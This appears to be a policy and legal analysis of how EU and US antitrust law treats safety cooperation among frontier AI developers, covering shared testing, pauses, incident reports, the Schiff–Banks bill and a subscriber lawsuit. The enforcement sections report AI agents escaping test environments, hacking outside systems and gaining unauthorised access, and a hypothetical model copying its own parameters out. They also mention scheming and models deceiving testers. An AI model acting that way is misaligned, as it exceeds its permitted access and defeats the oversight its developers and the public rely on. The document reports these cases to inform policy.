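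The discussion of collective benefits is in the sustainability chapter, so it may not cover AI safety. But the argument is more general and extends an older rule that benefits in a related market count when substantially the same consumers receive them.

Most shared testing would not need this proof, because it probably does not restrict competition. The proof matters for agreements that burden customers more, such as a binding safety minimum that delays releases.

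### An agreement that includes nearly everyone

The Commission accepts that even an agreement covering a whole industry can satisfy the fourth condition of Article 101(3), the ban on eliminating competition, if the parties still compete vigorously on at least one important aspect of their products. An agreement among all the frontier developers could therefore meet this condition.

The guidelines illustrate this with an example in which the producers of nearly all washing machines sold in the EU agree to stop making the three least efficient categories, which account for about 35% of sales. People who would have bought those machines would pay at least €40 to €70 more for another model, but the average buyer would recover the difference within one or two years through lower electricity and water bills. Advertising had failed to persuade people to switch. The Commission thinks this agreement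 restricts competition but probably meets all four conditions, because the producers still compete on price and innovation.

Wide coverage can even strengthen the case for an exemption. If only two of ten producers stopped making inefficient machines, many customers would buy them from the other eight. The Commission adds that such low coverage would limit the harm to competition as well as the benefit, for much the same reason.

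A testing agreement among all frontier developers could meet the fourth condition fairly easily, because its members would still compete on price, speed and capability. They would also compete to find faults if they kept separate safety teams.

A pause agreement is much more doubtful. The Commission tolerates a temporary loss of competition if it has no effect after it ends. But a developer that is three months ahead could lose its whole lead during a six-month pause, which might change who wins afterwards. The developers could reply that they would still compete on the price of existing models. That might satisfy the fourth condition, but it would not prove that the pause benefited customers.

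### The public-interest exception

Under a different line of cases, some rules fall outside Article 101(1) altogether, so nobody has to prove that they benefit consumers. The first was *Wouters* (C-309/99), decided in 2002, in which a lawyer who wanted to practise in partnership with accountants challenged the Dutch Bar's ban on such partnerships. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban could limit competition but upheld it because the Bar could reasonably think it necessary for the proper practice of the profession, including lawyers' independence and duty of secrecy.

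The Court applied the same reasoning to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006). Two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive for a banned steroid argued that the anti-doping rules broke competition law. The Court held that the rules pursued a legitimate aim, fair and healthy sport, and that the swimmers had not shown them to be excessive.

Anti-doping rules are an attractive model for AI safety. A private body sets a limit, tests competitors against it and suspends those who fail. If the *Meca-Medina* reasoning applied, developers could defend a similar scheme by showing that it served public safety and went no further than necessary. They would not have to show that the lives it might save count as a benefit to chatbot users.

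The Court greatly narrowed the public-interest exception in *European Superleague* (C-333/21), decided on 21 December 2023. FIFA and UEFA, the governing bodies of world and European football, required new club competitions to get their approval and threatened clubs and players who took part in unapproved ones. The Court held that the exception does not cover restrictions by object, which can be exempted only if they meet all four conditions of Article 101(3). A month later, it applied this limit to minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers.

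The guidelines cite *Wouters* in a footnote on legitimate objectives, but they came out six months before the Court limited *Wouters* in *Superleague*, so developers should not rely on the footnote alone.

Much now depends on how a court first classifies the agreement. A pause agreement is the most likely to need the exception, but also the most likely to be classified as a restriction by object. Developers could still try to rely on the exception for milder rules, such as a duty to let an independent body inspect a model before release.

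Even then, they would have to explain why an industry group should make such rules. The Dutch Bar had a legal power to regulate lawyers, and sports federations run the competitions they police. The Frontier Model Forum has no comparable role. *Superleague* also shows that courts expect a body that can keep others out of a market to use transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria. FIFA and UEFA had no adequate framework of that kind, and a forum that decided which models had passed safety tests would need one.

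### Asking the Commission first

Developers who are unsure can ask the Commission for a guidance letter. Under its October 2022 notice, the question must be new or unresolved, and a public answer must be useful to others. The Commission considers the economic importance of the products, the investment involved and the EU's priorities. It does not answer hypothetical questions, so developers would need a fairly complete plan.

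A letter does not bind courts or national authorities, and the Commission can change its position. But the Commission will generally not fine companies that relied on the letter in good faith, if they described the facts correctly. This would remove a cautious general counsel's largest fear, at least about the Commission.

The Commission can act quickly, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 it published a temporary framework for cooperation to address shortages. On the same day it sent the generic-drug association Medicines for Europe a comfort letter, which is a written assurance that it saw no breach of competition law. The association's members could coordinate the supply of urgently needed hospital medicines, provided they let other manufacturers join, kept records, exchanged no more confidential information than necessary and stopped when the shortage ended. In 2021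 a second letter covered an event that brought together companies able to help produce vaccines. The Commission withdrew the framework in October 2022.

The Commission has used the newer notice in less urgent cases. In July 2025 it issued letters about a plan by container-terminal operators to buy electric equipment jointly and a plan by carmakers to negotiate patent licences as a group. Both plans involved large companies and raised new questions, so size alone does not necessarily prevent a favourable answer.

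*Positive Collaborations* (Bar-Isaac and Withers, 2026) observes that competition authorities have historically preferred general guidance to strong protection, which makes companies less willing to cooperate. It also notes that companies working across borders tend to follow the strictest regime they face, so a letter from the European Commission might do little for developers who fear American lawsuits.

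Even so, shared safety testing is a good subject for a letter because the question is new, the market is important, and von der Leyen has offered to discuss support for the industry's safety efforts. The developers could describe who would run the tests, who would see the results and what they would keep from one another. A request to approve a pause would be far less likely to succeed, because the Commission would have to excuse what it normally treats as a cartel.

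### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act already requires frontier developers to do some of this work individually. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei proposed has been law in Europe since August 2025. Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them against attack and document the results. They must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

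A serious incident leads, directly or indirectly, to serious harm, such as a death, major damage to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Infringements of fundamental rights can also count, but a near miss normally does not.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Signatories evaluate their models for four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

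The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| Type of incident | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model parameters | Within 5 days |
| Death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Within 15 days |

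The code also recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but such encouragement does not displace Article 101.

The Act's duties weaken one argument for cooperation. When the law requires each company to meet a sustainability obligation itself, the Commission does not regard an agreement between competitors as indispensable for meeting it. If the Commission took the same view of AI safety, developers could not defend a restrictive agreement as necessary to comply with Article 55. They would have to show that the agreement achieved a substantially higher standard, or the same standard faster or more cheaply.

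### The first enforcement test

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office's first serious test concerned two incidents from that summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

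In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the companies had already provided documents voluntarily but that the Office found these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

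*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which it could open that month or in January. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

The main legal dispute is about the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute matters for incident sharing because many of the most instructive failures happen before release.

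### Why a report to the AI Office does not cover rivals

Suppose C's model escapes from a test environment and copies its parameters to an outside server. If the Act applies, C must tell the AI Office what happened and how it is responding. The report might describe an unreleased model, the weakness that let the model escape and when C expects to fix it. C then considers sending the same report to A, B and D.

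The law requires C to report to the AI Office but not to its rivals, so Article 101 applies to what C tells its rivals. A could also use the repair date in the report to time its own launch, whereas the AI Office does not sell models and has a legal duty to protect confidential business information.

The guidelines cover a similar situation in other industries. For example, EU rules sometimes let companies share data to avoid repeating animal tests, but the companies must leave out anything that reveals their market strategy and any technical details the rules do not require. C should therefore send its rivals a narrower warning, as with its earlier report on the biology attack.

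The AI Office could also issue the warning itself. It could combine C's report with others, remove anything that identified a developer and send the same alert to the whole industry. A developer that only received the alert would not be making an agreement with C. The Office took a small step in this direction in November, when it gave the Act's advisory forum an overview of technical developments that included incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Urgent alerts would be much harder, because its staff would have to understand an attack within hours and judge what they could safely reveal.

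Alerts based only on mandatory reports would also miss a great deal. C does not have to report an escape that it stopped in time, and if the lawyers are right about the research exemption, it may not have to report some successful escapes either. The other developers would learn of these incidents only if C chose to tell them, and C would have to justify doing so under Article 101.

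## American proposals for an AI safety exemption

A bill before the US Senate would spare C that effort in American courts. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would exempt safety warnings between AI developers and some agreements to delay a model from antitrust law, whatever the developers' market share. Article 101 would still apply to developers that sell in Europe.

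The bill follows two older American statutes, which also have no market-share limit. One protects joint research and the other protects warnings about cyberattacks.

### Joint research with smaller damages

In 1984 Congress passed a law for research ventures because it worried that fear of antitrust suits was keeping American companies from doing research together while their Japanese rivals did. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

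Under this law, a court must judge a joint venture under the rule of reason rather than condemn it automatically, and must consider competition in research as well as in products. If the members have also notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), anyone who wins a case against them recovers actual losses, interest and legal costs, but not triple damages. Members must send the notice within 90 days of signing, naming themselves and describing the venture's aims. The government then publishes a short summary, but it does not approve the venture and can still sue.

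The limit on damages can change a developer's decision. Suppose a shared test would save a developer $2 million but carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $3 billion judgment for triple damages. The expected cost of $3 million would outweigh the saving. Notifying the agencies would cut the judgment to $1 billion and the expected cost to $1 million, so the test would be worth running.

The evaluation centre that A, B, C and D set up would probably qualify, because the law covers experiments, the testing of engineering techniques and the exchange of research information. A centre run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could qualify too, although a court would treat their large market shares as evidence of possible harm. Incident reports are less likely to qualify unless they serve a joint research project.

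The law does not protect exchanges of information about prices, costs, sales or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them. It also excludes dividing up markets and most limits on how members sell their own products, so a promise to delay a member's model would get no protection. As under the EU research exemption, an excluded promise is not automatically unlawful, but ordinary antitrust law applies to it.

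In 2004 Congress gave similar treatment to organisations that write voluntary standards through an open and balanced procedure. It did not extend this treatment to the companies that take part in those organisations, so the law is of limited use to developers who write a common safety test.

### Warnings about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to a narrower activity. Private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another prevent or investigate them, for a cybersecurity purpose. They don't have to notify anyone.

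C could use this law to warn A about hackers trying to steal model parameters. It is less clear that C could share evidence of distillation, because the law does not count an action that solely violates consumer terms of service as a cybersecurity threat. A campaign that used stolen accounts would do more than violate terms of service, but one that only asked a chatbot millions of questions might not. A model that deceives its testers, or explains how to grow a pathogen, is not attacking a computer system.

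Congress wrote the 2015 law to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it about six weeks later. Short extensions kept it in force until January 2026 and then until 30 September 2026. Its protection after that date depends on a further extension, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent incident database.

### Which risks the Schiff–Banks bill covers

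The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, to give the Schiff–Banks bill its full name, defines its subject by danger. It covers the potential for an AI system to:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or be developed by them, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
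- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health;
- substantially weaken the ability of people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down;
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The definition includes models in development and testing, so it covers failures before release that the EU's AI Act may not cover. It also expressly includes distillation, which fills the most obvious gap in the 2015 law.

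The listed risks leave out many ordinary safety problems, such as chatbots that invent facts, flatter their users or encourage self-harm. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran tests on each other's models. The tests for scheming and sabotage would qualify because they concern human control, but those for made-up answers and sycophancy would not.

The bill requires developers to act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, and other purposes can make up no more than an insubstantial part of what they do. If a third of a joint test programme measured factual accuracy, the whole programme might lose its protection. Developers would do better to test factual accuracy in a separate project and have lawyers review that project in the usual way.

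### What developers could tell one another

Two or more companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they acted in good faith and solely to address that risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the exemption could protect a shared computing cluster as well as an incident report. The companies would not need to notify anyone of these exchanges.

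The bill uses the 2015 law's definitions of a participant and of antitrust law. Participants include private companies and American state governments but not foreign powers, which seems to rule out the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Antitrust law includes state antitrust law consistent with the federal rules, so the exemption would probably also protect against similar claims under state law.

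The permission to exchange information does not cover price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or "exchanges of price or cost information". The 2015 law has nearly the same list, but it also names customer lists and information about future competitive planning, which Schiff and Banks left out. Checking C's specimen incident report against both lists shows the difference.

| Entry in C's report | Schiff–Banks bill | Exclusions in the 2015 law |
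|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got help with a biology task | Protected | Not excluded |
| Design of the new filter | Protected | Not excluded |
| Running cost of the filter | Excluded | Excluded |
| Names of the two drug companies | Not on the excluded list, but C must show a security purpose | Probably excluded as a customer list |
| The next model's score on a weapons test | Probably protected | Uncertain |
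| Release date | Not on the excluded list, but hard to justify | Excluded as future planning |

The shorter list is defensible because A and B may need the customers' names to find the same thief in their own systems, and they can't coordinate a delay without discussing future releases. But they don't need C's release date to act on a warning. Congress could restore the exclusion for future planning in exchanges that are not part of an agreed delay, with little loss of safety.

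### Agreements to delay a model

The bill's second permission would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI if their exclusive purpose was to reduce a covered risk. The 2015 law has no similar provision. The permission would protect the core of a pause agreement, which would risk automatic condemnation under current American law.

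The bill's only procedural requirement is that, before the delay begins, the companies send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction. They do not need a reply, and they do not have to show that a model has failed a test. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for the delay, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could begin a year-long pause on the day they sent the notice.

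A safety law might reasonably let rivals agree to limit testing, because some tests are themselves dangerous. Developers might agree, for example, not to use the live internet to test an agent that is good at hacking. But wording that allows this could also cover a promise to test less because testing is expensive. That promise would fail the purpose test, but a plaintiff or an official would first have to find out about it.

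The text bans price fixing and boycotts in exchanges of information, but not in agreements on delay. This may be deliberate, since an agreement to withhold a model could look like a boycott of the customers who want it. A pause that included a price agreement would still have difficulty qualifying for the exemption, because fixing prices does not reduce any of the listed risks. Even so, Congress could easily add that no agreement on delay may cover prices or divide up customers.

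The sponsors said little about the bill's provision on delaying a release. The press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating defences, mostly against Chinese espionage. Its list of key provisions does not mention release delays. Google's vice-president for government affairs praised the bill for letting companies share intelligence and work together on standards and benchmarks. Gail Slater, the former antitrust chief, now at the think tank American Compass, called the exemption "well crafted" to limit the risk to competition when rivals share information. Her support is significant because she has warned about concentration in AI, but her statement is also about sharing and defence.

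### Who has to prove what

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a developer would have to raise it in court and prove, as more likely than not, that it acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the exemption covers. The developer could not count on early dismissal of a lawsuit, because its purpose is a question of fact. Plaintiffs would ask for emails, and an executive's email saying that a pause would also help the company's margins would be evidence against the defence.

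Companies that receive information must use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If B passed C's weapons score to B's sales staff, B would lose its protection. C would apparently keep its protection, which is sensible because C could not have controlled what B did.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that did not qualify. The court could also stop one that did qualify, if the Attorney General showed that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The developers would then have to end the agreement but would not owe damages. This would help guard against a well-meant mistake, such as a shared archive of working attacks that is easy to steal.

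It also gives the government of the day considerable influence over pauses. The covered risks include China's development of threatening AI. An Attorney General who opposed a slowdown could argue that a pause in California would let Chinese developers catch up and so increase the total danger. The developers who had agreed to the pause would answer that the danger they had found was greater, and a judge would have to choose between the two forecasts.

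The bill bars the government from releasing the notice of a pause to the public and allows officials to use it only to decide on and pursue such an injunction. Secrecy makes sense when a notice describes an unpatched weakness. But the research statute requires at least a public summary, and customers who never learn of a pause can hardly challenge one that does not qualify for the exemption.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

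Robert Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June. It covers nearly the same risks as the Senate bill but gives officials more power. Developers would have to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General about a delay. Either could remove the exemption by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The Senate bill leaves that judgement to a court and gives the FTC no role.

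Latta's version gives developers much less certainty, because an official could withdraw their protection on a broad ground after they had relied on it. It is also narrower on delay, because it protects exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, whereas the Senate bill protects the agreement to delay itself.

On 13 July, ten days before introducing their own bill, Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment to the annual defence policy bill that probably proposed the same exemption. Because Congress passes the defence bill every year, it attracts proposals that might not pass alone. The amendment is listed on the page of the Congressional Record headed *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which in this context keeps an amendment available for later rather than rejecting it.

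*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law by then, and there is no sign that it has since. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, so the provision could still return.

The separate bill, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee with Banks as its only cosponsor and appears to have remained there, according to *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site wtfvote.us. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican on the committee, told a hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,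 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

### Guidance from the agencies

The FTC and the Justice Department could reduce some of the doubt without Congress by issuing new guidance. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines, which included the 20% safety zone, on 11 December 2024, arguing that court decisions and changes in technology had made them unreliable. They advised companies to consult the statutes and case law. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his later suspicion of an exemption does not reflect a general dislike of guidance.

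The agencies had already withdrawn a more relevant safe harbour in 2023. Their policy statements on health care had protected surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each figure, and none could account for more than 25% of it. The rule depended mostly on how the companies exchanged information. Developers could adapt it for quarterly totals of attacks, but not for urgent warnings, which lose most of their value in three months.

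In February 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments on new guidance. The Mercatus Center responded, as did the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics, which are both often sceptical of antitrust intervention. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines yet.

Developers can meanwhile ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2000 the department gave a favourable answer to the Electric Power Research Institute, an energy research body whose members wanted to exchange cybersecurity information. Developers could reasonably request a similar letter for a common bioweapons test. Miller describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

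But neither guidelines nor a letter can stop a customer from suing, and the customers of four AI companies have now done so.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The slowdown lawsuit of 18 September, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, was brought in the federal court for the Northern District of California under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying American subscribers to those services. They seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, and they have asked for a jury trial.

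The complaint alleges that the companies reached the agreement largely in one day. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it within hours. Stan quotes the complaint's description of a pact "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation came when OpenAI's policy chief said that three of the companies had been working together for weeks.

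The plaintiffs' theory is that subscribers pay each month for a product they expect to improve, so rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly reduce what a subscription is worth. Suppose five million people pay $20 a month and the slowdown makes the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber loses $1 a month, so together they would lose $30 million over six months, and triple damages would be $90 million.

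Proving this would be hard. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Four executives who praise the same essay may share an opinion without promising anything. The plaintiffs would then have to show that a model came out later or weaker than it otherwise would have, which is difficult when the industry still releases new models every few weeks. The statement about joint work is their best evidence, but companies can work together on safety without coordinating how fast they develop models.

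The complaint does not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns, and the plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. A judge would therefore have to separate the executives' requests to the government from their offers to one another, and Amodei's essay contained both.

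No ruling in the case has been reported. If the Schiff–Banks bill had been law in September, it would not have ended the suit automatically. The companies would have had to prove their purpose, and any agreement to slow down would have required prior notice to the Justice Department.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei's best argument, the usual one for a coordinated pause, is that a careful company that stops alone is overtaken and loses its influence. Huamani reports that he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which it would not have to join. The *Buist* complaint helps his case because it shows that merely proposing such conversations in public can lead to a claim for triple damages.

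The agencies have no general power to grant a waiver that binds private plaintiffs. However, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, provides a little-used alternative. When the president finds a threat to national defence, companies can make a voluntary agreement under government supervision and use it as a defence in an antitrust case. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The Act requires more supervision than Amodei asked for, which many of his critics would consider an advantage.

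Altman welcomed a federal framework for safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce took a similar view of the law and preferred guidance to an exemption. Their opinion is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby that is generally unsympathetic to antitrust enforcement, although the experts were anonymous and not a representative sample. They can argue that courts already allow reasonable cooperation and that every exemption encourages other industries to ask for one. But guidance helps least against private plaintiffs, and a company must still pay to defend a suit that experts expect to fail.

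The administration says the companies are building a barrier against competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. An established developer already has a good product to sell during a pause, while a start-up may run out of money before it can release its first. The leading companies might also shape the rules for ending the pause, or a shared test, to suit themselves. This objection is strong against a slowdown but much weaker against sharing an attack method, which puts no burden on a newcomer and may protect it from the same attack.

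Hanley and Rao, who called the waiver request a ruse, distrust a private slowdown for related reasons. Critics of such a slowdown can propose that a public authority set the pace instead. A law would bind developers that refused to join a pact, voters could remove the people who wrote it, and it would largely remove the antitrust problem. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned more strongly against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. But a legislature may need a year to pass a law about a danger that developers discovered last week, and in mid-September President Trump was dismissing efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

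These arguments support treating the two halves of the Schiff–Banks bill differently. There is a strong case for protecting the exchange of attack methods and test results, and most of the critics' objections don't apply to it. The case for protecting private pauses is much weaker, at least without a time limit and some outside check on the danger.

### What a test of conduct gains, and what it risks

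The Schiff–Banks bill would protect companies too large to qualify under a market-share threshold. OpenAI and Google could warn each other about a bioweapons jailbreak without defining a market or estimating how many people use Gemini. They would keep their protection even if their sales tripled or more developers joined. Unlike the EU research exemption, the bill would protect only work on the dangers it lists.

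However, developers and courts would have to argue about purpose, which is harder to prove than market share. Two companies with 8% of a market can prove their share with a few accounts once the market is defined, but to show an exclusive security purpose they would have to prove a state of mind, possibly years later and in front of a jury. Almost every safety measure also has some commercial value, since a model that resists theft protects its owner's profits as well as the public. A strict reading of "insubstantial" could therefore deny the exemption to the developers who most need it, while a loose reading could let an ordinary business deal qualify if the companies added a paragraph about safety.

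A mistake would also do more harm than under a market-share threshold, because the bill would let companies that serve most of the market agree to hold back their products. The bill has no equivalent to the ban on eliminating competition in Article 101(3). The Attorney General could end a protected agreement for making AI more dangerous, but not for leaving customers without a choice.

The bill also does not require members of a sharing group to admit anyone else. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could exchange every serious attack they found and leave a start-up to discover the same attacks on its own. The start-up's users would be less safe, and its larger rivals could advertise the difference. A market-share threshold does not require open membership either, but exclusion matters less when the group's market share is small. Because of the risk of exclusion, access should be open under the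 EU's rules on standards and the Court's *Asnef-Equifax* judgment. The American bill has no equivalent provision.
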